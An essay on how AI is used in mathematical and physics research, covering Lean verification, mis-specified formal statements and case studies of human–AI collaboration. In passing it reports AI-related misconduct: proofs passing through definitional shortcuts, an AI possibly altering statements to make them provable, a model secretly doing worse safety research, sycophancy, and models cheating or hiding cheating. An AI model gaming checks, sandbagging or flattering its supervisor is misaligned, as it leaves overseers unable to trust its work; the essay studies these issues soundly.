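So far AI has had a mixed record at making new concepts. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues showed a model many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. Mullainathan was more impressed when an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. He called it a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, although it drew on ideas from the literature.

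In August the mathematician Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, still counted reformulating problems and creating concepts among the contributions people make. He compared AI to high-speed rail, which takes travellers much further but doesn't choose the destination. He thought AI worked best when people had already specified what to search through.

In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of writing out a solution with so much repetition that checking a few places can expose a bad one. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She called it "some alien craziness" and said it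 resembled neither of the two codes she named for comparison.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only rearrange known concepts. It fits better with Guo's point about specifying the search, because a person, Subhash Khot, had stated the conjecture in advance and Lean could check the proof. Nobody had to recognise the strange code as promising, which is the step where Einstein failed in 1912, because a checked proof was enough to show that the code worked. No checker could have shown that Khot's conjecture was promising when it was new, since its value lay in how much of the field it would explain.

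The person's part came afterwards. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the central test in the proof was supposed to guarantee. Astra put together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. Her question was about how the parts of the proof fit together, and she could ask it because she knew what any such proof would need.

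She also thinks there may be another proof, based on a different code that she finds natural. Finding it would mean choosing a framing by what it helps people understand, which Lean can't check.

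## Can a person safely combine components they cannot fully check?

Once a researcher has chosen a framing, AI can supply components for it much faster than the researcher can check them. Some will be wrong, and even a low error rate adds up when the result depends on all of them.

### Forty components

Suppose a result needs 40 components, and each is 98 per cent likely to be right. If the errors are independent, all 40 are right with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the researcher catches and fixes nine errors in ten, each component has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the chance that all 40 are right rises to about 92 per cent.

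But AI components don't fail independently, because components from one model tend to share its misconceptions. This can make the 45 per cent too low. If a single misconception caused every error, the 40 components would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that all were right would be 98 per cent. The 92 per cent is more likely to be too high, because the checker is often another model with some of the same misconceptions. Suppose it misses half of the errors because it would have made them too, and catches nine in ten of the rest. Each component is then wrong 1.1 per cent of the time after checking, and the chance that all 40 are right is about 64 per cent.

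None of this counts faults in how the components fit together, which can occur even when every component is correct. The chance of missing such a fault rises quickly with the number of components, as the earlier count of pairs showed.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an error that arose during the review of ten proofs OpenAI announced in August 2026. One proof included a condition on the probability of failure, with a bar over a letter to indicate failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to be about success. An early audit raised an objection that was reasonable for the altered formula, but the proof didn't contain that formula. Someone who checked only the objection's reasoning could easily have agreed with it.

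### What a Lean proof secures

Software can remove most of these errors if the components are formal proofs. Formal proofs used to take too long to write for everyday research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

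If all 40 components are lemmas in one Lean proof, Lean also checks that they fit together, as it would have for the five lemmas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes the strong claim that a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can't be wrong unless the checker is. The checker has had at least one bug that mattered, but it is still far more reliable than 98 per cent.

Lean can't check whether a statement is the one somebody meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right and that Lean accepts as properly written. It is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

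Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. Suppose someone defines uniform convergence in Lean by requiring the largest gap to fall below every number ε ≥ 0, when it should be every ε > 0. No gap is less than zero, so no functions converge under this definition. Lemmas 2 and 4 are now true only because they both begin "if functions converge to a limit", which never happens. An AI could prove them in a line or two, and Lean would accept both proofs. The researcher would discover the mistake only at lemma 1, which claims that certain sums do converge and is now false.

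Real projects have had the same trouble. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions work on the theory of gases in which a statement referred to a class of functions whose definition allowed only the zero function. Lean accepted the statement, but a human reviewer caught the mistake. In one swarm of AI researchers, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a subtler case from a reference work on mathematical functions. A translation of a theorem's Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics passed as faithful, but two of the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion would follow from them. The project now tests for this by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and checking whether the old proof still works, which would show that the proof never depended on the conclusion.

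### Two versions of an Erdős problem

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem of Paul Erdős with a proof in Lean, without human help. The problem is number 124 on a website that collects Erdős's problems. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the proof was a big deal. Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem would first have to confirm that the Lean statement was correct and that nobody had already solved the problem.

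Thomas Bloom, who put the problem on the website, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two obscure problem collections from 1997. The version in the original paper was harder, and the proof did not appear to apply to it. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, though he called this pure speculation. So the proof was correct, but Erdős may have meant to ask a different question.

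Comparing the Lean statement with the printed one wouldn't reveal this. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) distinguishes translation mistakes from cases where the source leaves out a detail or doesn't say what its author intended. Aristotle proved problem 728 in January 2026, but the website's statement of the problem was vague and left out details. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it wasn't clear at first whether the proof had settled the intended version.

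It is hard to say how often this matters. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems, only 6.5 per cent were "meaningfully correct", and it presents Lean proofs as the remedy. Lean proofs would catch bad reasoning, but a solution that answers a misread question would still pass.

### Who checks the definitions?

A statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can check them even if nobody can follow the whole proof. Some statements and their definitions are already too long to check easily. Buzzard's Xena post describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of new code.

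The classification of finite simple groups, which took people thousands of pages to prove, now has a formal proof from the company Axiom. The definitions that its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anybody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. A slightly wrong definition of a group would probably have made the theorem false, and the proof would have got stuck, which is how lemma 1 exposed the bad definition above.

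According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), the policy of Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that contains these definitions, is to treat definitions from AI as untrusted at first. Confidence in them grows as reviewers try to find flaws in them and later results build on them. The paper also mentions a project that has two reviewers approve each statement before anyone writes the proof, which keeps an AI from quietly changing the statement into something it can prove.

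People make plenty of mistakes here too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised and reviewed 50 theorem statements from a leading journal, then had AI models audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50, or 22 per cent, far more than the 2 per cent in the arithmetic above. They also found seven others where the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. So a person does this kind of checking much better with AI than without it.

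*EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalises research in economics and computing, also found that most of its errors came from matching Lean statements to papers, and calls this step the main bottleneck. Its reviewers see the paper's statement beside the Lean one, along with a translation back from Lean by an AI that hasn't seen the paper. This should catch many errors, though the same kind of back-translation failed to reveal the contradictory assumptions in *Beyond LLM Judge*.

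Anyone relying on a Lean file also has to find out which claims it covers. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample, which is all a disproof needs. The papers cover infinitely many counterexamples, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out. A researcher who wanted to build on the infinite family would need to check what supports that broader result.

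### A true theorem with the wrong explanation

Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, its Lean proof may differ from the proof on paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that incorrectly factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem was proved even though the argument they had supplied was wrong.

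They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about fluid motion. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. This doesn't affect the final theorem, which Lean has checked. But someone who reused the paper's lemma in a different proof would be relying on a component that Lean hadn't checked in that form.

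A formalisation tool can also repair an error before the researchers notice it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a draft proof from ChatGPT, which Aristotle then formalised in Lean. Afterwards the researchers noticed that a central map in the draft didn't have the property they needed, which confused them because the formal proof was already finished. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they discovered that Aristotle had found the gap and replaced the map with one that worked.

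For a while, these researchers had a true theorem but misunderstood why it was true. That would not have mattered if they had only wanted to use the theorem. But an integrator who has to repair or extend a result also needs to know why it is true, and Lean does not detect when someone's explanation differs from the proof in the file.

### Work that no machine can certify

Interpretations of data, literature surveys and conceptual arguments have no formal statement to check. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, people judge the result by a measurement. In normal science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was well run and what its result means, but further experiments settle many of their disagreements. In conceptual research, people think and argue until they reach a view, but they never observe whether it is right. He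 puts philosophy and futurism in this last category, along with much of the work on how AI might become dangerous and what overall strategy would prevent it.

One project can involve all of these. Suppose an AI reports that a new training method cut a model's cheating from 10 per cent of tasks to 1 per cent. Anyone with the computing power can rerun the test and confirm the number. A researcher needs other experiments to find out whether the model cheats less or just hides it better, such as tasks with planted traps to catch cheating that would otherwise be easy to miss. Whether 1 per cent is low enough to let the model help build its successor is a conceptual question, and researchers may not learn the answer until it is too late to use it.

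A researcher can open 20 of the citations in a literature survey and see whether they support the text, but this won't reveal papers that the survey left out. A rough test for omissions is to ask somebody in the field for ten papers that should be there and count how many are.

When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they judge whatever produced it. Most readers of a string theory textbook, for example, trust it because physicists wrote it. Carlsmith calls judging the work itself output-focused evaluation and judging what produced it process-focused evaluation, and he expects the second to matter more as the first gets weaker. AI can strengthen output-focused evaluation by splitting a judgment into smaller ones, or by having two systems argue opposite sides. Carlsmith doubts that this works without limit. A huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work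 in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them, and human physicists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory. He is more hopeful about evaluating AI research at the level of the best human researchers, which is all he thinks the first stage needs.

Carlsmith also says that a safety case, the argument that a particular AI is safe to use, is always partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of the risk. Combining is the integrator's job, and in mathematics Lean can check it as well as the components. But a researcher in AI safety could combine 40 sound experiments badly, and other people could catch the mistake only by thinking about it.

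### "X and only X"

A test shows that a component does what the test measures, but not that it does nothing else. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. His example was an AI-written program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that it works by running it on thousands of scrambled cubes, but no number of runs would show whether it was also using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

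Training has the same gap. Developers can easily reward a program for solving cubes, but they can't write a simple score that also checks that it does nothing harmful, because they would have to know in advance which harms to look for. Yudkowsky thought this would give an advantage to whichever team cared less about safety, since that team could reward cube-solving alone and proceed.

Christiano agreed that this was a problem. He hoped a smarter AI with access to the weaker one's internal workings could point out any side effect the weaker one had aimed for. Researchers would also need ways to find the rare situations in which an AI behaves badly. He thought both were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

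How much a component can do beyond its intended purpose depends on its form. A yes-or-no answer leaves very little room for anything else. A Lean file leaves more than one might expect, because it is also code that runs on somebody's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran them in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. A long plan leaves the most room, which is why the relay objection was strongest for plans.

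A researcher can reduce the risk by keeping less of what the AI returns. Someone who understands the method in the cube program can write their own short program and discard the AI's, along with the phone signals. This works only for components the researcher can understand well enough to rebuild, and rebuilding them uses up some of the time the AI saved.

### Is a colleague any different?

Scientists relied on work they couldn't check long before AI. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much of modern science would be impossible otherwise. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Some wouldn't have known how the others had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concluded that relying on an expert can be more rational than thinking for oneself. He also argued that either people can know things without having the evidence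 for them, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to anyone in it.

Not all mathematicians accept this for their own subject. Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He wouldn't say he knows that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, the 99 physicists didn't know their own result.

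If Hardwig is right, being unable to check a component is not by itself a reason to refuse it. Whether to accept it depends on the grounds for trusting it. In a later paper (1991), he argued that trust in a colleague rests on character as well as ability. The colleague has to be honest and careful, and know the limits of their own competence.

Researchers can judge an AI's ability much as they judge a colleague's, and they can test it more extensively. They can give a model a thousand problems with known answers, or ask it the same question 50 times in slightly different words. Evidence of character is harder to get. Carlsmith notes that people often have good reason to think a colleague is mostly trying to do good research and not just to please them, but may not have good reason to think this of an AI. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some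 safety research without saying so.

An AI's record also goes out of date more easily, because a developer can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight. Tanswell and Berg, who write on the philosophy of mathematics, argue that people can't be confident that such tools will keep working as expected, even if they become far more reliable than they are now. Their argument is a good reason to keep testing, though it seems too strong if it means that we can learn nothing from testing.

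The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, comes to a similar view from his own research. He is happy for an AI to supply the key idea of a proof, but is more suspicious of its arguments than of those from a colleague whose work he knows. He would reconsider if good evidence showed that a system made fewer mistakes than people on some task. Even then he would want independent audits to continue, because a system may do worse after an update or on a new subject, and nobody would notice if everyone had stopped checking.

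### When ideas cost almost nothing

When a model gives Idrissi a promising argument, he asks two or three other models what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. The other models' objections often save him time. He doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because the models' errors aren't independent, which was also the problem with the 92 per cent figure.

When he reads the work himself, he looks partly for particular mistakes, such as an extra assumption or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. He finds that a model can write a good deal of sensible mathematics around one such mistake, and that polishing the text makes the mistake harder to see. He also needs to read the objections, as the missing bar showed.

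Checking takes time, and there is more and more to check. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, the mathematician compares AI's effect on generating ideas to the internet's effect on the cost of communication. People can now generate thousands of theories for one scientific problem, and the bottleneck has moved to verifying and evaluating them. At one hour per theory, checking a thousand would take one person about six months of full-time work.

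A check can also become less trustworthy when ideas are easy to produce. Suppose a quick review passes every good idea and 5 per cent of the bad ones. If people submit only ideas they have already thought about, perhaps one in five is good, and about 83 per cent of those that pass will be good. If an AI supplies so many ideas that only one in a hundred is good, that figure falls to about 17 per cent, even though the reviewer is just as careful. To get back to 83 per cent, the review could pass only about one bad idea in 500. Lean easily meets that standard when checking whether a proof is valid, but a researcher reviewing surveys or conceptual arguments would have to read far more slowly or find a way to discard most of the bad ones first.

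## What has research shown when a person held the whole problem?

An AI's ideas can be worth reading even when most are bad, if a few are very good. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question that had been open for 42 years, even though about four in five of its arguments were wrong.

Several researchers described projects like this in late 2025 and early 2026, when AI was already useful for research but usually needed somebody to direct it. Only months later, in October 2026, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote that a model can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no help from a mathematician.

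### The ball at the bottom of the bowl

In 1983 the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a fast method for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The simplest method takes every step in the steepest downhill direction. Nesterov's method also carries over some of the previous step, much as a rolling ball keeps its momentum. He proved that the function's value quickly approaches its minimum. But the bottom of the bowl may be flat, with many equally low points, and nobody had proved that the method settles on one of them rather than drifting among them forever.

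Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, started from a standard simpler version of the problem, in which the ball rolls smoothly instead of jumping from point to point. GPT-5 Pro couldn't solve it in one attempt. It produced many arguments, and Jang and Ryu threw out the wrong ones, kept a list of facts that held up, and decided when an approach was exhausted. When an idea looked new, even if only partly right, they asked the model to develop it.

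The resulting proof is short. Suppose the ball keeps coming back to two different lowest points, a and b. For any lowest point z, mathematicians already had an "energy" E_z that combines the ball's height, its speed and its position relative to z. This energy never rises, so it approaches a limit. The new step was to subtract one energy from the other. Most of the terms cancel, leaving an equation for h, which is the squared distance from the ball to a minus the squared distance to b:

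t × (rate of change of h) + 2h = E_a − E_b

Here t is the time. The right-hand side approaches a limit, so h approaches half of that limit. But if d is the distance between a and b, then h is close to −d² whenever the ball is near a, and close to d² whenever it is near b. A quantity that approaches a limit can't keep coming close to both values unless d is zero, so a and b are the same point.

Ryu and several other researchers had missed this subtraction in earlier attempts. In most previous work, researchers tried to show that certain running totals stay finite. This approach works if the ball has slightly more friction. Jang and Ryu suspect that with Nesterov's amount of friction the totals can be infinite even when the ball settles, so people may have spent years trying to prove something false.

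Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Ryu spent about 12 hours over three days on the smooth version and a few more days on the original. Jang and Ryu are confident they could have done the second part without AI in a day or two. They are probably right, because another group saw their first announcement on 21 October and had its own proof of the second part by 24 October.

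Later they found that GPT-5 Pro could prove the smooth version from a single prompt, though only on the third try. But the prompt, which James R. Lee had sent them, ended by suggesting that the model compare pairs of possible resting points, and that is much easier to suggest once someone has seen the proof. GPT-5 and its successors failed when asked to prove the original version directly. So a good part of the human contribution was deciding to do the smooth version first.

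The first version of the paper contained a mistake that counts against relying on a human integrator. Besides its main result, the paper claimed partial results for a ball with less friction, using an argument that looked like a natural extension of the main proof. Jang and Ryu checked this argument less carefully because it was for a side result, and they later found an error that invalidated all of it. They had understood the problem as well as anybody, but that didn't help with a part they had decided not to check closely.

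### Three round trips through a grid

In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes a problem he had worked on for several weeks while writing a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. The problem uses a grid of m × m × m points. Three arrows start at each point, and each leads one step along a different direction of the grid. An arrow that would leave the grid re-enters on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved it for m = 3, which has 27 points and 81 arrows, and wanted a method for every larger m.

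His friend Filip Stappers found solutions by computer for each m from 4 to 16, then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's words. Claude tried 31 approaches and changed the framing several times. In the most useful framing, it added up a point's three coordinates and took the remainder after dividing by m. Every arrow raises the remainder by one (or takes it from m − 1 back to 0), so if points with the same remainder form a layer, every arrow leads from one layer to the next.

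Random search within this framing found solutions for particular sizes but no general rule. After several dead ends, Claude went back to a solution from its 20th attempt and saw that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. It wrote a program based on this, which worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. All this took about an hour. Stappers then tested the program on every odd m up to 101, and it never failed.

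Claude did a lot of the integrating here. It dropped approaches that weren't working, and it recognised an old result as useful once it knew more about the problem. Stappers mostly made up for its poor memory. He told it to write down the outcome of each attempt before starting another, had to remind it every two or three programs, and restarted it after errors that lost some of its results. NicholasKees and janus had expected a researcher to supply memory like this, but they had also expected the researcher to steer.

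Knuth then wrote a proof, because testing a program up to 101 doesn't prove that it works for every odd number. Kim Morrison soon formalised the proof in Lean. To see how special Claude's answer was, Knuth also counted the solutions of the same general kind and found that exactly 760 work for all odd m. Another researcher, Maximilian Reitbauer, had the help of two models in finding one that is simpler than Claude's, number 369 on Knuth's list. Knuth remarked that he would have found it himself by reading through the list carefully, which is fair, though he drew up the list only after seeing Claude's answer.

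Even values of m went less well. Claude got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly. On a second attempt of about four hours, it ended up making its search faster instead of looking for a general construction. Stappers suggested a better tool for the search, which then found solutions within seconds. Someone who knew only the search program would have counted the extra speed as success, but Stappers could see that they still had no general rule.

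Other people finished the even case within days using different models. Ho Boon Suan got a working program from one of OpenAI's models and then a 14-page proof from another, and said he hadn't needed to edit the proof. Keston Aquino-Michaels used GPT and Claude together and found a simpler construction.

### A physics paper in two weeks

Physicists often have to decide whether a long calculation has left something out, while mathematicians can run a program or check a proof. Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz wanted to find out whether Claude could do such a calculation if he supervised it through text prompts and never touched a file himself.

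When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles whose shape physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. At one value of this number, the usual approximations give nonsense. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) set out to correct the prediction at that value. He chose the problem partly because physicists already understood the principles and he was confident he could do the calculation himself.

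The statement of contributions in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.5 with all the calculations, simulations and figures, and with preparing the manuscript. Schwartz conceived and directed the project, guided Claude, validated the calculations and took full responsibility for the paper. This is close to the division of work that Licklider wanted in 1960, but in his version the computer didn't write the paper.

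Schwartz had dreamed of getting the whole paper from a single request. It took more than 110 drafts over two weeks, though he says such a paper usually takes a year. He described Claude as fast and tireless but also "eager to please", which is dangerous when the supervisor already has an answer in mind. He also compared it to a second-year graduate student who needs close checking, according to *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026).

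Because Schwartz could have done the work himself, he was well placed to judge it. For the same reason, the case is good evidence that AI can save an expert time, but it offers little evidence about whether a person can direct a calculation they couldn't do themselves.

Another physics project relied on AI for more of the ideas. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and amplitudes are numbers that physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is. Physicists had long assumed that one class of gluon amplitudes is zero in the simplest approximation. OpenAI and physicists at four institutions showed that these amplitudes aren't zero when the particles move in a particular arrangement. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) recounts that people worked out small cases by hand, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a general formula, and an internal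 OpenAI model proved it in about 12 hours. The small cases also gave the physicists a way to test any formula the model proposed.

### Finding something else

An AI can also return something valuable that nobody asked for. In September 2025, five mathematicians with different interests met at a programme at Brown University and found that they all wanted to know about the same quantity. It concerns the possible orders of a deck of cards. A series of allowed swaps turns some orders into others, and all the orders between two given ones form an "interval". The mathematicians wanted to find the intervals that were most complicated by a certain measure.

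A group of mathematicians asked Adam Wagner at Google DeepMind to try AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and keeps improving the ones that score best. It ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. While the group was trying to understand the code, Jordan Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. Those lines described intervals shaped like enormous cubes in many dimensions. Geordie Williamson, a member of the group, told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

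AlphaEvolve could not point out the cubes because its score measured something else. The mathematicians found them by asking why the program worked, and recognised that the cubes mattered because they knew the rest of the subject. They released a paper in January 2026, about three months after the overnight run.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues were studying the ways a sphere can sit inside certain spaces, using equations of higher and higher degree. Theory predicted a pattern in the limit as the degree goes to infinity, but in their examples it appeared almost immediately. They worked with two people then at DeepMind, and Google's models proved a simple case. The proof was so clear that the mathematicians noticed a structure they had missed, and from it they saw how a much more general argument should go. They sketched this argument and the AI filled in the details.

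The second step, from a sketch to a full proof, is becoming routine. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, describe doing this in machine learning theory. The first step is more interesting for the question of who integrates, because a component from the AI changed how people saw the whole problem. Vakil didn't know whether to credit the idea to the mathematicians or the model. He first said he would have found the proof himself with enough time, then that he wasn't sure, and finally that the paper might very well not have happened without the AI.

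### Tao's division of labour

Each of these projects had a handful of people at most. The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in September 2024, divided a problem among many volunteers and a lot of software.

The project was about operations that combine two things to get a third, and the rules those operations can obey. For example, let x∘y be the winner when x and y meet in a game of rock, paper, scissors (or x itself if they are the same). The order doesn't matter, so x∘y = y∘x, but the grouping does, since (rock∘paper)∘scissors is scissors while rock∘(paper∘scissors) is rock. So the rule that order doesn't matter does not imply the rule that grouping doesn't matter. Tao listed 4,694 rules that use the operation at most four times and asked, for every pair, whether the first implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 questions, or about 22 million.

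The volunteers settled all the questions by April 2025 and used Lean to check the answers. Automated provers, an older kind of software that searches for proofs by fixed methods, produced a large share of the answers, while language models contributed fairly little. People invented new constructions for the questions the software couldn't settle.

Nobody had to hold all 22 million answers in mind. If one rule implies a second and the second implies a third, software can add the implication from the first to the third. A correct answer to one question also never requires changing another question. The five-lemma proof was harder to divide because repairing lemma 4 changed what lemmas 1 and 2 meant. Tao did the most important integration at the start, when he chose a problem whose parts could be combined with little further thought.

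Terence Tao thinks AI could make division of labour much more common in mathematics. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he says mathematicians have always had to frame problems, plan a strategy, carry it out, check the results and write them up themselves. AI and formal verification could supply whichever skills a group lacks.

The Decoder calls this a first in history, which is a bit strong, since the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups also shared the work. But they mostly divided up the cases of the theorem, and each still had to plan, prove and write up their own cases. Tao is describing a division by type of work, in which someone with good guesses but weak technique could leave the technique to a machine.

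He adds that how much automation people can use before they get "slop" depends on how strictly they check the work. The cases fit this fairly well. Because Lean checked every answer, Tao's project could accept work from strangers and from software. Schwartz had no such check, so he had to supervise one model through draft after draft.

Nicholson (2026) reports in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* that Tao uses AI in his own work for literature searches, code, plots, routine calculations and quick tests of whether an approach is worth pursuing. He expects the scarce skills to be choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result. In the spring of 2026, he also thought AI was a poor source of deep original ideas, and compared the models to jumping robots that could clear a six-foot wall but couldn't plan a route up Everest. Within months, AI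 systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, so at least that part of his reasoning needs revising.

### Who noticed what

Most of the wrong arguments in Ryu's project could be caught by checking the steps, which took skill but not much knowledge of the whole problem. People who understood the whole problem were more useful for judging direction, where a reviewer checking one step at a time would have found nothing wrong. Jang and Ryu could tell when they had exhausted an approach, Stappers could tell that a faster search wasn't a general solution, and Ellenberg saw that a special case was more interesting than the original question.

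But AI sometimes found a problem before the person did. When Ryu used ChatGPT to prepare lecture notes, it found errors in his reasoning, some of them major, and occasionally a simpler proof than his own. It also quickly ruled out unproductive directions during the work on Nesterov's method. In its 29th attempt at Knuth's problem, Claude showed that many plausible-looking approaches could never work, so it didn't have to try them one by one.

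AI can also find connections between parts. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) includes an account from a mathematician who said AI had found a link they had missed between their doctoral thesis and another of their own papers. A person who does all the integrating alone will miss some connections.

The model and two experts all failed to notice that the claim about a ball with less friction was false. Formalizing the argument in Lean would have exposed the gap, but few people in 2025 would have done that much work for a side result. Knuth, who was 88, was glad to have Morrison's Lean proof because, he wrote, he had been making more errors lately.

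### How common is this way of working?

These are unusual projects, but using AI for mathematics no longer is. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share had been only 4 per cent in April. In August, 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

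Disclosure statements in papers give only a rough idea of how many used AI. In mid-September De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read all 152 new preprints from one week in two areas of mathematics. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for things like language or figures, and 6 reported not using it. The other 85 had no statement. The share that used AI for the mathematics was between 35 per cent, if none of those 85 did, and 91 per cent, if all of them did. De Bie thinks the lower figure is probably an underestimate.

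Some of the later rise may also come from people becoming more open. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors to ask for a statement, and several promised to add one. The publisher Springer told the board of De Bie's journal that by the end of the year it would require statements with all new submissions.

Knowing that AI helped with a theorem doesn't tell us who integrated the work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence, based on over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists developing a specific research question usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. But when they were still exploring possible directions, they often asked the AI what to investigate, which gives it some influence over the framing before the person has chosen one.

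The scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after only about a third of their requests, though they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers without sending another message. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, so most of it was far more ordinary than what Ryu or Schwartz did. All three researchers work for OpenAI or receive payment from it, and the scientists had all joined an OpenAI plan for academics.

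Researchers' habits are also changing too fast for any of these counts to stay accurate for long. In Hall's Scientific American report on AI-assisted proofs in cryptography, a doctoral student says their way of doing research has "nothing to do with" how they worked two months earlier.

### The missing failures

The researchers in these cases chose to write about them, and people rarely write up failed attempts with ChatGPT. Tao described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". If 1,000 mathematicians each try an open problem with AI and 2 per cent succeed, they will produce 20 papers, the same number as if 40 try and half succeed. A reader who sees only the papers can't tell which happened.

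Failures are probably becoming more common because an attempt takes so little effort. Tao now tries "crazier things", and Idrissi has gone back to years of notes on ideas he had saved for later. This is a good use of AI even if most attempts fail, but it makes the successes harder to interpret.

A team that included Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano did report its failures. In 2025 they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any of these results in a few months, but the team got each in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. Improving on about one in three is a high rate, though a computer could score every attempt at these problems.

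Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that many researchers stop talking to a model once they see that nearly everything it produces is slightly wrong. Schmitt puts up with the errors and takes the good ideas. The published stories come mostly from people who persist as he does, so they may describe an unusually patient group.

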